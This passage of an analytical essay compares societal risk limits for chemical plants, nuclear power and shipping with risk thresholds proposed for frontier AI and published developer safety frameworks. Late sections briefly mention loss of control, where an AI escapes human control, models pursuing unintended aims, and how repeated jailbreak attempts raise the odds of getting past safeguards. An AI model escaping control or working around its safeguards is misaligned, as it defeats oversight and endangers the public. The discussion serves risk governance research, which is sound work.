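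The gap depends on how harm grows with the number of deaths. If every death counts equally, the equivalent probability is 0.011 and the line is nearly right. If harm grows with the cube of the number of deaths, the equivalent probability is 0.11, almost 11 times what the line allows. The line would be exactly right only if an accident with ten deaths were as bad as one with 100, because then only the total frequency of accidents would matter. Jongejan thinks that assumption is hardly realistic.

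The regulator could respond by raising the line to 2/n². Under the square rule, a plant with only one accident scenario is just acceptable if that accident kills ten people at a frequency of 0.02 per year, or 100 people at 0.0002 per year, and both points lie on this line. But a plant whose F-N curve touches the line at both points has an expected harm of 3.98, almost twice the limit of 2. A line that suits plants with one kind of accident is therefore too lenient for plants with many, and lowering it to correct this makes it too strict for the first group.

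### Adding up the harm

The simplest alternative is the weighted risk integral, the kind of score that HSE's ARICOMAH tool calculated:

Σ f(n) × n^α

The score passes Evans and Verlander's test. With α = 1, the ten-death system scores 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the hundred-death system scores 0.01 × 100 = 1. Together they score 2 against a combined limit of 2, so combining two just tolerable systems gives a just tolerable whole. This works for any α, because the scores add up in the same way as the limits.

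Jongejan uses Bedford's work to show when the weighted risk integral accurately measures expected harm. If accidents that kill n people happen independently with frequency f per year, the chance of exactly m of them in a year is e⁻ᶠ × fᵐ / m!. For a frequency of 0.01 per year, the chance of one accident is 0.0099 and the chance of two is 0.00005. The expected harm is therefore very close to the frequency times the harm of one accident. If that harm is n^α, adding these products over all accident sizes gives the integral.

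That result needs two further assumptions. The first is that the harm of an accident depends only on how many people it kills, which Slovic and his colleagues rejected. The second is that people's attitude to accidents of one size doesn't depend on how often accidents of other sizes occur. Jongejan doubts this, because someone judging the frequency of ten-death accidents will probably also consider how many smaller accidents there are.

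The weighted risk integral has the same splitting problem as a limit line. If every company gets the same maximum score, a company that splits in two doubles its allowance. This happens whenever each company gets a fixed allowance, whatever the formula.

Minimising expected disutility avoids this because it sets no allowance. The regulator chooses the safety measures that reduce expected harm most, so making one of the two tanks safer has the same value whoever owns it. But this rule alone would always favour closing the plant, so the regulator also has to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it.

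Expected disutility is not the only standard of rational choice. In *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, Momal develops a theory from the work of Farmer, who drew the first limit line for nuclear releases, and claims that the theory goes beyond expected utility. It is meant for hazards such as nuclear accidents, which engineers can make rarer but not less severe. Such a theory might justify a concern about large accidents that a simple sum cannot express. The airline example would still count against the limit line, because it assumes only that a change of ownership should not make the same flights acceptable.

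### Which replies hold

The slope a regulator chooses for a limit line implies a judgement about how bad accidents of different sizes are, so it is wrong to defend limit lines, as some do, as needing no agreement about this. For a plant with only one scenario, choosing an exponent of 2 is the same as saying that harm grows with the square of the deaths, but the regulator does not have to defend that choice as a harm function.

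Transparency is a better argument, at least for the curve. A weighted score of 0.01 with α = 2 could mean one death per century or an accident that kills 1,000 people every 100 million years, and an F-N curve shows which. But a regulator can publish the curve and still base the decision on the score. The Dutch government also found that local councillors had trouble judging safety from a curve.

The strongest defence of a limit line is that it works as a screen, separating plants that need a closer look from those that do not. Saving effort is a weak reason to screen this way, because the analyst must first build the F-N curve. HSE's *Development of an intermediate societal risk methodology* describes a study, done in 2003 and revised in 2004, of what a "rapid" tool would need to distinguish sites better than ARICOMAH with less work than a full F-N curve. Once an analyst has the list of scenarios,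 adding up the harm is as quick as drawing the curve.

One reason to use limit lines despite their inconsistent verdicts is that their errors are bounded. A plant fails the line C/N² if, for some N, the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people is above C/N². The sum of frequency times deaths squared over all its possible accidents must then be greater than C. If the plant passes and cannot kill more than 1,000 people, that sum is at most about 13 times C. For the line C/N, with the same cap on deaths, the expected deaths per year are above C if the plant fails and at most 7.5 times C if it passes. Two plants with the same total can therefore get different verdicts only if that total is between C and the maximum for the line.

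These errors are smaller than the 100-fold differences between teams' frequency estimates in the ASSURANCE project, but unlike those differences, they always favour the same plants. A refinery with many kinds of accident can pass with several times the harm of a filling station that fails. The line is therefore a poor guide for ranking plants or choosing between designs, even where it is adequate for identifying plants that need attention.

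Similarly, Jongejan thinks a formal link between limit lines and expected utility theory will be hard to establish, but accepts the lines as practical tools for roughly balancing risk against other interests.

Using a limit line as a screen is harmless only if neither passing nor failing decides whether a plant is accepted. British operators must still reduce risks that are already below the upper line until they are ALARP, which should catch a plant that passes despite having many preventable accidents. When the Dutch line for chemical plants was an orientation value, an authority could accept a plant above it if it explained why, so it could approve one with a single rare accident and few expected deaths. The Dutch nuclear criterion is binding and allows no such exception.

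## Whether a limit line avoids putting a price on deaths

A limit line contains no sums of money, which was part of its appeal to HSE in 1988. But money can still be a factor when a regulator chooses the height of the line, when an inspector applies it to a plant, and when an operator decides how far to reduce a risk already below it.

### Applying the line and reducing risks below it

An authority can apply a limit line without putting a price on deaths. The invented plant from the second section fails the Dutch line whether the remedy costs a thousand pounds or a hundred million. Cost matters only if the authority can make exceptions, as the Dutch government did for Schiphol.

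Below the line, the ALARP test usually needs a price on deaths, because the operator must compare the cost of a measure with the deaths it would prevent. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work in 2024/25, in 2025 prices. About three-quarters (£1,694,000) represents the loss of life, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output, insurance and legal work. HSE recommends these values for most cost-benefit analyses of safety measures, but also advises analysts to test other values because these are uncertain.

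The figure applies to small reductions in many people's risk, not to the life of a known person. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, give the example of a measure that lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 for each of 100 people over ten years. The measure prevents one death on average, but nobody can identify the person saved.

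The price justifies very little spending to prevent rare accidents. The invented plant has 3.44 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths per year, so preventing all of its fatal accidents is worth about £780 a year. Preventing only the still-night burst, which would kill 200 people, is worth £45 a year. Even if costs became grossly disproportionate only at ten times the benefit, the limits on spending would be £7,800 and £450 a year. These figures leave out injuries, damage to the town and any extra weight for large accidents.

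An operator can also decide whether to adopt a safety measure without a calculation. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes cost-benefit analysis as an aid to judging what is reasonably practicable. But a manager who rejects a £50,000 measure by judgement has still decided that preventing those deaths is not worth £50,000.

### Which price to use

Countries calculate the value of a prevented death in different ways. According to Spouge and Skjong, Britain surveys people on what they would pay for a lower risk, while the United States infers the value from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Some European countries still count only the economic output that the dead person would have produced, which gives low figures. In 2012 dollars, the values for road safety were $2.8 million in Britain, $4.5 million in Norway and $9.1 million in the United States.

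The International Maritime Organization (IMO) bases its value for preventing a death on an index that combines national income with life expectancy. The idea is that money spent on safety is no longer available for health care and other things that lengthen lives, so beyond some price a safety measure does more harm than good. IMO's value was $3 million, from 1998 data, and Spouge and Skjong recalculated it as about $7 million. Germany and IACS, an association of the bodies that certify ships, proposed $8.7 million in *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024). According to DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)*, the committee then agreed to an updated threshold, and IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) confirms that IMO has approved the revised guidelines.

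Analysts can calculate the cost per prevented death with or without subtracting the money a safety measure saves. Suppose a sprinkler system costs $10 million, saves $4 million in fire damage and prevents one death on average. Its gross cost per prevented death is $10 million and its net cost is $6 million, so it meets a threshold of $8.7 million only on the net figure. Germany and IACS recommended looking at the gross figure first, because analysts could otherwise make a measure look better by crediting it with more economic benefits.

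### How revenue sets the height of the shipping line

In IMO's method for passenger ships, money determines the height of the limit line itself, on the principle that a ship may impose more risk if it contributes more to the economy. Spouge and Skjong explain and update the original calculation, which Norway submitted to IMO in 2000.

1. Divide the number of people killed in airline accidents by the airlines' revenue. The study uses airlines because they have high safety standards and report accidents openly.
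2. Multiply the result by the ship's yearly ticket revenue. This gives an acceptable number of expected deaths per year for the ship.
3. Find the line F₁/N that allows this number of expected deaths, using the sum for a full curve from the second section. F₁ is the acceptable number divided by (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), with one term for each passenger.
4. Set the upper line ten times above this benchmark and the lower line ten times below it.

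The table shows both versions for a typical ferry that carries passengers and vehicles.

| | Original, 1990s data | Update, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|
| Airline deaths per $1 billion of revenue | 5.1 | 0.73 |
| Passengers on the ferry | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| Ticket revenue per year | $14 million | $50 million |
| Acceptable expected deaths per year | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Sum in brackets | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Benchmark frequency of fatal accidents, F₁ | 8.9 × 10⁻³, rounded to 10⁻² | 4.7 × 10⁻³, rounded to 5 × 10⁻³ |
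| Upper line | 10⁻¹/N | 5 × 10⁻²/N |
| Lower line | 10⁻³/N | 5 × 10⁻⁴/N |

The original study also calculated a benchmark for the crew. It divided all deaths at work in Norway and the United States by the two countries' economic output, which gave 0.9 deaths per $1 billion. For a ferry with total revenue of $45 million and a crew of 132, this gave a benchmark of 7.3 × 10⁻³, which also rounds to 10⁻².

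Airlines became seven times safer per dollar between the two versions, but the limit per passenger hardly changed. By Spouge and Skjong's own figures, a rise in revenue per passenger place from about $8,200 to $50,000 a year cancelled out the improvement, although they attribute this to lower revenue per passenger. Under this method, a ferry company that doubles its fares doubles the number of deaths it is allowed, although its ships are no safer and no more useful to passengers.

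The study partly avoids this by using an average revenue per passenger for all ships. The upper line then becomes 5 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of passengers)/N, which has no monetary term. But the $50,000 is still part of the coefficient, and someone has to decide whether to update it when fares rise. The benchmark also depends on the year chosen. The study used the 414 airline deaths of 2012 as representative, but the number was much lower in 2013 and much higher in 2014.

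The benchmark is not a price for preventing a death. At the updated upper line, a ferry may cause about one death for every $137 million of ticket revenue. This ratio compares total deaths with total revenue, not with the cost of preventing the next death, which might take only a $10,000 alarm. Spouge and Skjong therefore recommend using the line as a guide to where cost-effective measures may exist, and using the value of a prevented death to help decide whether a measure is necessary.

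### Heights that come from accepted hazards

The formulas for the British and Dutch lines include no revenue or other sums of money. The justifications for the lines rest on risks that people already accept, at Canvey Island and in national accident statistics. But cost may have influenced what people accepted. Closing the plants at Canvey, for example, would have been expensive.

Spouge and Skjong accept comparisons between industries for individual risk, because a person's chance of dying means much the same in any industry. They reject them for societal risk because industries differ in size and in the benefits they bring. In their view, Schiphol's failure to meet the line for chemical plants showed only that the line did not suit airports. The 1991 British transport study made some allowance for size by scaling its limit for ports to tonnage, and one oil and gas company scales its lines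 to the value of its assets.

A limit line that ignores size and benefits rewards companies for splitting up, as the previous section showed. A line that rises with revenue avoids this but allows companies that earn more to cause more deaths. Neither line shows whether those deaths could be prevented cheaply.

### The price that a limit implies

Any limit that a regulator enforces implies a minimum price per prevented death. Suppose an accident that would kill 100 people at a plant is four times as frequent as the limit allows, and a measure that costs £1 million and lasts 25 years would bring the frequency down to the limit. The table compares the implied price per prevented death under the old Dutch line for plants and under HSE's working line, without discounting.

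| | Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² | HSE's working line, 10⁻²/N |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency before the measure | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Frequency after the measure | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Expected deaths prevented in 25 years | 0.00075 | 0.75 |
| Cost per prevented death | £1.33 billion | £1.33 million |

A regulator who insists on the measure under the Dutch line acts as if preventing a death were worth at least £1.33 billion, about 590 times HSE's value. Under the British line, the same spending is good value. If the regulator grants an exception because the measure costs too much, that decision instead implies a maximum value for preventing a death.

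The measure's other benefits barely change the Dutch result. If the accident would also destroy £500 million of property, the measure prevents an expected loss of only £3,750 over the 25 years. Aversion to large accidents has a larger effect. With an exponent of 2, 100 deaths count as 10,000, and the cost falls to £13.3 million per weighted death, still about six times HSE's value.

The implied price also varies from plant to plant. If a £1,000 valve would achieve the same reduction, the price under the Dutch line is £1.33 million per death, but a regulator who enforces the line requires the reduction whether it costs £1,000 or £1 million. Jongejan's proposal to make societal limits stricter where safety is cheap would reduce this variation, but the regulator would then have to estimate the cost of safety at each kind of plant, so the height of the line would again depend on money.

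### Whether an implied price is as objectionable as a stated one

Many people find it wrong to put a price on a life. A defender of limits can argue that a limit defines what one party may not do to another, and that its cost is a side effect. If a company has no right to expose its neighbours to more than a given risk, the regulator need not ask what compliance costs, just as a court does not ask what it would cost a thief to return the goods.

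Like Hansson's argument from rights, this defence supports limits on individual risk better than limits on societal risk. In the example above, the people near the plant may each face a risk far below the individual limit, and the societal limit applies only because there are 100 of them. The regulator is then limiting total deaths on behalf of society, and it is reasonable to ask what else society could do with the money.

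Whether a limit causes more deaths than it prevents depends on where the money would otherwise go. If a health service paid for the measure, £1 million would prevent more deaths in almost any other use. If a chemical company pays, the money saved by dropping the measure would go to its owners and customers, and only a small part of it might ever prolong anyone's life. A high implied price therefore doesn't prove that a limit causes more deaths than it prevents, but it is a reason to ask the regulator for another justification, such as the harm a large accident does to a community.

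A stated price has the advantage that people can dispute it, for example by asking why HSE uses £2.26 million when the United States uses several times as much for road safety. An implied price is harder for the public to dispute because it appears only when somebody divides the cost of a measure by the deaths it prevents. But stating the price does not make decisions fully comparable. Jongejan warns that the assumptions behind cost-benefit studies of safety differ so widely that a project with a better reported balance of costs and benefits may not be the better project.

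A regulator who uses a limit line doesn't have to announce a price on deaths but still has to weigh lives against money. This may satisfy people who object only to announcing the price. Anyone who objects to the weighing itself also has to object to every limit that the regulator would relax if meeting it cost too much, and the history of the Dutch limits suggests that most limits are of this kind.

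### The Swiss scale for deaths, injuries, water and soil

Deaths are only part of the harm from a large accident, and Switzerland has a way to set limits on other harms without converting them into money. *Beurteilungskriterien zur Störfallverordnung (StFV)* (Hösli, Gerber and colleagues, 2018) is guidance from the Federal Office for the Environment on how authorities should apply the Major Accidents Ordinance, which came into force in 1991. The guidance converts each kind of harm into a severity value between 0 and 1.

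The scale is logarithmic. One death has a value of 0, and a tenfold increase in any harm adds 0.3, so 1,000 deaths have a value of 0.9. An accident counts as severe from 0.3 upwards, the value for ten deaths. For each harm, the table gives the threshold for a severe accident and the amount treated as equal to one death.

| Harm | Threshold for a severe accident | Equal to one death |
|---|---|---|
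| Deaths among the public within 30 days | 10 | 1 |
| People injured | 100 | 10 |
| Rivers and lakes, volume polluted | 1 million m³ | 100,000 m³ |
| Rivers and lakes, area covered by oil | 1 km² | 0.1 km² |
| Loss of drinking water from a groundwater source | 10,000 person-months | 1,000 person-months |
| Soil that nobody can farm or garden | 0.02 km² for a year | 2,000 m² for a year |

A person-month is one person without their water supply for one month. The authorities count the loss even if the town has a backup source. They normally measure harm by deaths and water pollution, and consider injuries or soil pollution only in special cases, such as a release of a highly active substance that would injure many people but kill few.

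For each kind of harm, the analyst draws a curve like an F-N curve, with the severity value on the horizontal axis. If the curve enters the unacceptable zone, the operator must reduce the risk. In the transition zone between unacceptable and acceptable, the authority weighs the need for protection against private and public interests in the plant, including the cost of safety measures. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance of 27 February 1991 on Protection against Major Accidents* (1991) requires accidents to be less likely the more the need for protection outweighs those interests. A price on deaths can therefore enter here too, although the ordinance does not specify one.

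The scale contains exchange rates, though Hösli and colleagues do not discuss them as such. It equates one death with ten injuries, including injuries that need only outpatient treatment, whereas HSE's appraisal values equate a death with about 50 injuries that each cause a week or more off work. The scale also equates one death with the loss of 2,000 m² of soil for a year, an area smaller than a third of a football pitch. If a death is valued at £2.26 million, so is a year's use of that land. This rate has limited use in practice because the soil measure mostly stands in for contamination that the other measures miss, but it shows that a common scale can contain prices that few people would accept if they were written in pounds.

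Keeping the curves separate limits the damage from bad exchange rates, because the authority never adds polluted soil to deaths. But under this approach, an accident that kills nine people, pollutes 900,000 m³ of a lake and cuts off drinking water for 9,000 person-months is below the severe threshold on every measure, although it is clearly worse than one that kills ten people and does no other harm.

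The scale leaves out property damage, so a fire that destroyed an empty business district would have a severity of zero. Swiss environmental law protects property only if people need it to live, as with houses, or if damage to the natural environment affects it, as with waterworks. Hösli and colleagues consider both cases covered by the measures for people and water.

The Swiss method is most useful where a harm has a natural unit and people can agree on how much of it would be a disaster. One example is evacuation, which the nuclear limits described earlier ignore. A regulator could count the person-months spent away from home and limit how often a given total may occur, as the Swiss do for lost drinking water. The same method might work for some harms from AI other than deaths.

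Switzerland still had to consider cost after setting limits in natural units. In 2001 the authorities began a trial of fixed criteria for pollution from roads and railways. These proved disproportionate for existing routes and oil pipelines, so a working group replaced them in those cases with a cost-benefit test. Fixed criteria still apply to industrial sites and new routes, where safety measures are usually cheaper to build in.

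## How limits on AI risk are set today

No regulator appears to have set a limit on how often an AI system may cause an accident that kills many people. Developers write most of the limits themselves, usually as a list of abilities that a model must not have unless the company adds certain safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in some other way, and most chose abilities.

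### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for limiting the risk itself. The paper, from a research organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold. One is a compute threshold, a set amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is easy to measure early on but is a poor guide to risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

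A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers specified safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it helps the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Companies can test for abilities much more reliably than they can estimate risk. But the harm from an ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can access the model, and how well society is prepared.

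A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the limit might be that a new system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A limit line on an F-N graph is also a risk threshold.

In 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. Koessler and colleagues warned that this could make capability thresholds too strict. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that capability thresholds still mainly capture whether harm is possible. They add that this makes it harder for a company to justify its safeguards, because the safeguards are not tied to particular accidents.

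### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the steps by which a model could contribute to a disaster, and finally identify the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a fuller method. The company translates its limit on risk, called a risk tolerance, into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the model's ability and one for the strength of the safeguards. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the ability and the safeguards determines the third.

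As an invented example, suppose a company's model may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a successful attack on a power grid, and 50 groups attempt such an attack each year. The company has two hacking tests, and for each one, experts estimate how much a model that passes it would help a group.

| Model's ability | Added chance of success for each group | Added chance per year, without safeguards | Share of misuse that safeguards must block |
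|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the easier test | 0.02 points | about 1 point | 90% |
| Passes the harder test | 0.1 points | about 5 points | 98% |

A company whose safeguards block only 90% of misuse cannot release a model that passes the harder test. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks. In practice, the company then has to limit the model's abilities.

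The result depends heavily on the estimates. If 500 groups attempt an attack instead of 50, a model that passes the easier test adds about 1 percentage point to the risk even with the safeguards, which is ten times the tolerance. The estimates of the teams that assessed the same chemical plant differed by a factor of 100, even though they had decades of equipment failures to draw on.

Campos and colleagues suggest that companies get risk estimates from structured surveys of experts. For example, the experts might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a crime group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar method by Murray and colleagues, in which the analyst breaks an attack into steps, makes an estimate for each step assuming the attacker has no AI, uses test results to estimate how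 much AI would help, and combines the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyberattacks. Loss of control, where an AI system escapes human control, has no comparable history to base estimates on.

### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

One argument for setting a risk threshold in advance is that companies otherwise have a strong incentive to call whatever risk they estimate acceptable. A threshold also gives different dangers a common unit. Without one, a company could accept a far higher chance of a thousand deaths from a cyberattack than from a biological weapon, and its capability thresholds would not show the difference. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would be enough to make the treatment of different dangers consistent. A better reason for a threshold is that it obliges the company to act on its estimates.

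Risk thresholds also let companies choose their safeguards, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But a regulator has to check every estimate.

Koessler and colleagues say the main objection is that these estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers do not have a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

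A risk threshold can also shift motivated reasoning to the risk estimate, since a company that cannot change the limit can still lower its estimate. One remedy is to split the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, each would judge one stage, such as acquiring the organism or releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the result, but it does not remove errors they share. If five assessors each estimate half the true probability for their stage, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value. Regulators could also calculate the risk themselves, as HSE has done for British chemical sites.

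Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to be held responsible for every effect. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count. They think limits are most justified where a single event causes large-scale harm and no company that built on the model could be held responsible instead. Accidents that kill many people at once could easily meet both conditions.

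Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the AI Now Institute, that nobody can assess a system's safety without knowing its use. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no test for vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's score on a set of puzzles does not show how well it would choose military targets. This is an objection to capability thresholds at least as much as to risk thresholds, because companies usually test capabilities outside any specific use.

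Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and would rely mainly on those to make decisions. If a risk estimate exceeded its threshold, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto a release. Companies could rely more on risk thresholds as risk estimates improve.

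An AI risk threshold that a company can override resembles the Dutch orientation value for chemical plants, except that a public authority decided whether to depart from the Dutch value. The AI company judges its own decision unless the law requires it to explain that decision to someone outside the company.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose the level of risk. A regulator can look at the risks people already accept, copy the limits of other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries' limits. But the limits on societal risk described earlier differ by a factor of up to 100,000 for accidents with 1,000 deaths, so an AI regulator's limit would depend on which one it copied. Koessler and colleagues mention the Dutch nuclear criterion as an example of strictness about large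 accidents, but they don't propose it for AI.

Some think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. The method used in shipping allows more deaths where revenue is higher. It would suit AI poorly because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a company's revenue.

The level also depends on what the limit covers. For rocket launches, American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI regulator would similarly have to choose what period a limit covers and which causes of harm it counts. A yearly limit fits the business cycle, but developing a biological weapon can take several years. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might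 include harm caused by criminals using a model but leave out harm to workers replaced by AI.

Campos and colleagues want a risk tolerance to combine probability and severity over a period of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to measure, they would accept a numerical probability for a described event. Their example is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A regulator would still have to define "damage" and decide whether the 10% limit applies to each model or to all models combined.

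Both papers favor having regulators set the limit. Campos and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Until a regulator sets such a limit for AI, they want companies to publish their own tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A company that publishes no tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can hardly see it.

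### What developers have written down

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored the safety policies that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. They derived their 65 criteria from Campos and colleagues' proposal, which also came from SaferAI. A policy scores 0% on a topic it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

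Meta scored 22% for defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other companies scored below 10%. No company stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity, though two gave a number of deaths.

| Company | Harm the company aims to prevent | Probability it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | not stated |
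| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | not stated |
| Meta | Described outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define | not stated |

xAI and OpenAI have chosen numbers of deaths, which go on the horizontal axis of an F-N graph, but no frequencies, which go on the vertical axis. Britain's nuclear limit uses the same number of deaths as xAI, 100, and adds a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year. Without a frequency, nobody can check whether a company has kept to its limit until a disaster happens.

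The definitions also imply exchange rates between deaths and money, much as the Swiss scale does between deaths and polluted soil. xAI treats 100 deaths and $1 billion as the same threshold, which equates one death with $10 million, close to the American value for road safety. OpenAI's figures are vaguer, but if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, one death or grave injury corresponds to $100 million.

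Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, because it regarded its thresholds for this risk as exploratory. xAI also defined no tolerance for loss of control. A numerical limit would be hardest to justify for this kind of risk, but neither company has published any other definition of what level would be acceptable.

The policies were also vague about safeguards. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed. Safety engineers set such targets. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of safety integrity levels, which rate the reliability of protective systems. At the lowest level, a system may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and at the highest, it must fail less than one time in 10,000.

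A target of 1% would be in the second-lowest level, but this comparison makes an AI safeguard look more reliable than it is, because a determined user can keep trying to get past it, while a valve's failure rate does not depend on anyone's intent. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

If a company cannot make its safeguards strong enough, its remaining option is to stop. Four companies shared the highest score, 50%, for committing to this. OpenAI promised to halt development at its "critical" level of ability. Meta's promise applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so it might not apply where another company's model could do the same. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

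These scores measure how closely each policy matches SaferAI's idea of good practice. Low scores therefore partly reflect that AI companies have not adopted methods from nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that those methods took decades to develop. The scores are also based only on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, so its scores describe an older version.

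### Adding up different risks

Companies usually decide separately whether each kind of risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' policies often have no rule for total risk, or only an implicit one, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

An f-N chart has a similar weakness because it shows each accident scenario separately. If a model adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a 1,000-death disaster in each of four risk areas, the total is about 0.4% a year. The model would fail a 0.2% limit on its total risk but pass a separate 0.2% limit in each area.

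Risks of death can be combined by adding their frequencies, as an F-N curve does. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that aggregation works as easily for AI, because its harms also include manipulation, discrimination and loss of privacy, which have no obvious common unit. The risks can also affect one another, for instance if a cyberattack disables the hospitals that would treat victims of a biological attack. But these difficulties don't justify leaving out the part of the total that can be counted in deaths.

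### What the EU and California require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code requires them to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users switch off or avoid. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often left out such margins.

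The Code lets a company express its risk estimates in words or numbers. The company may rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or combine a probability such as "unlikely" with an impact such as "high". The Code's numerical example uses the placeholders "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR", so it does not show how large an acceptable risk might be. A developer could therefore follow the format without publishing anything that an outsider could compare with a risk limit for a chemical plant.

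A company must also explain in a report why it went ahead with a model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards, hold back the model or withdraw it from the market. These duties are closer to the ALARP regime than to a limit line, since the regulator judges the company's reasons. Under ALARP, however, British inspectors can also compare a company's reasons with HSE's tolerability boundaries.

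California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vague commitments, since a company that promises to keep jailbreaks below 1% is easier to fine than one that promises appropriate safeguards.

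### Whether an AI race has weakened the limits

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers are discarding safety standards that survived the Cold War. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and society's representatives should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on each person's annual risk of death, the same figure that HSE later adopted for members of the public.

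No such process has produced a limit for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, developers have set their own tolerances, which they justify by citing a supposed race with China and speculative dangers to human existence. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse developers of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering and changing its meaning. A traditional safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a limit somebody has already set. Google DeepMind instead proposed using a safety case to help set the limit.

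The historical contrast is less sharp than they suggest. Farmer worked for an organization that developed reactors when he drew the first limit line, and officials at HSE wrote the fifty-death criterion. Experts have often proposed the numbers, and governments have accepted them afterwards. But those experts published numbers that others could dispute.

The claim that limits have weakened is strongest for military systems and critical infrastructure, the paper's main subject, because an AI model that becomes part of a weapon or a power station should meet the standards that already apply there. The claim is weaker for chatbots, which had no earlier limit on deaths.

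Stelling and colleagues provide more direct evidence that competition affects the limits. The Anthropic policy they scored allowed the company to reduce its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a comparable clause, whereas a chemical company cannot raise its risk limit on the grounds that a competitor has built a more dangerous plant.

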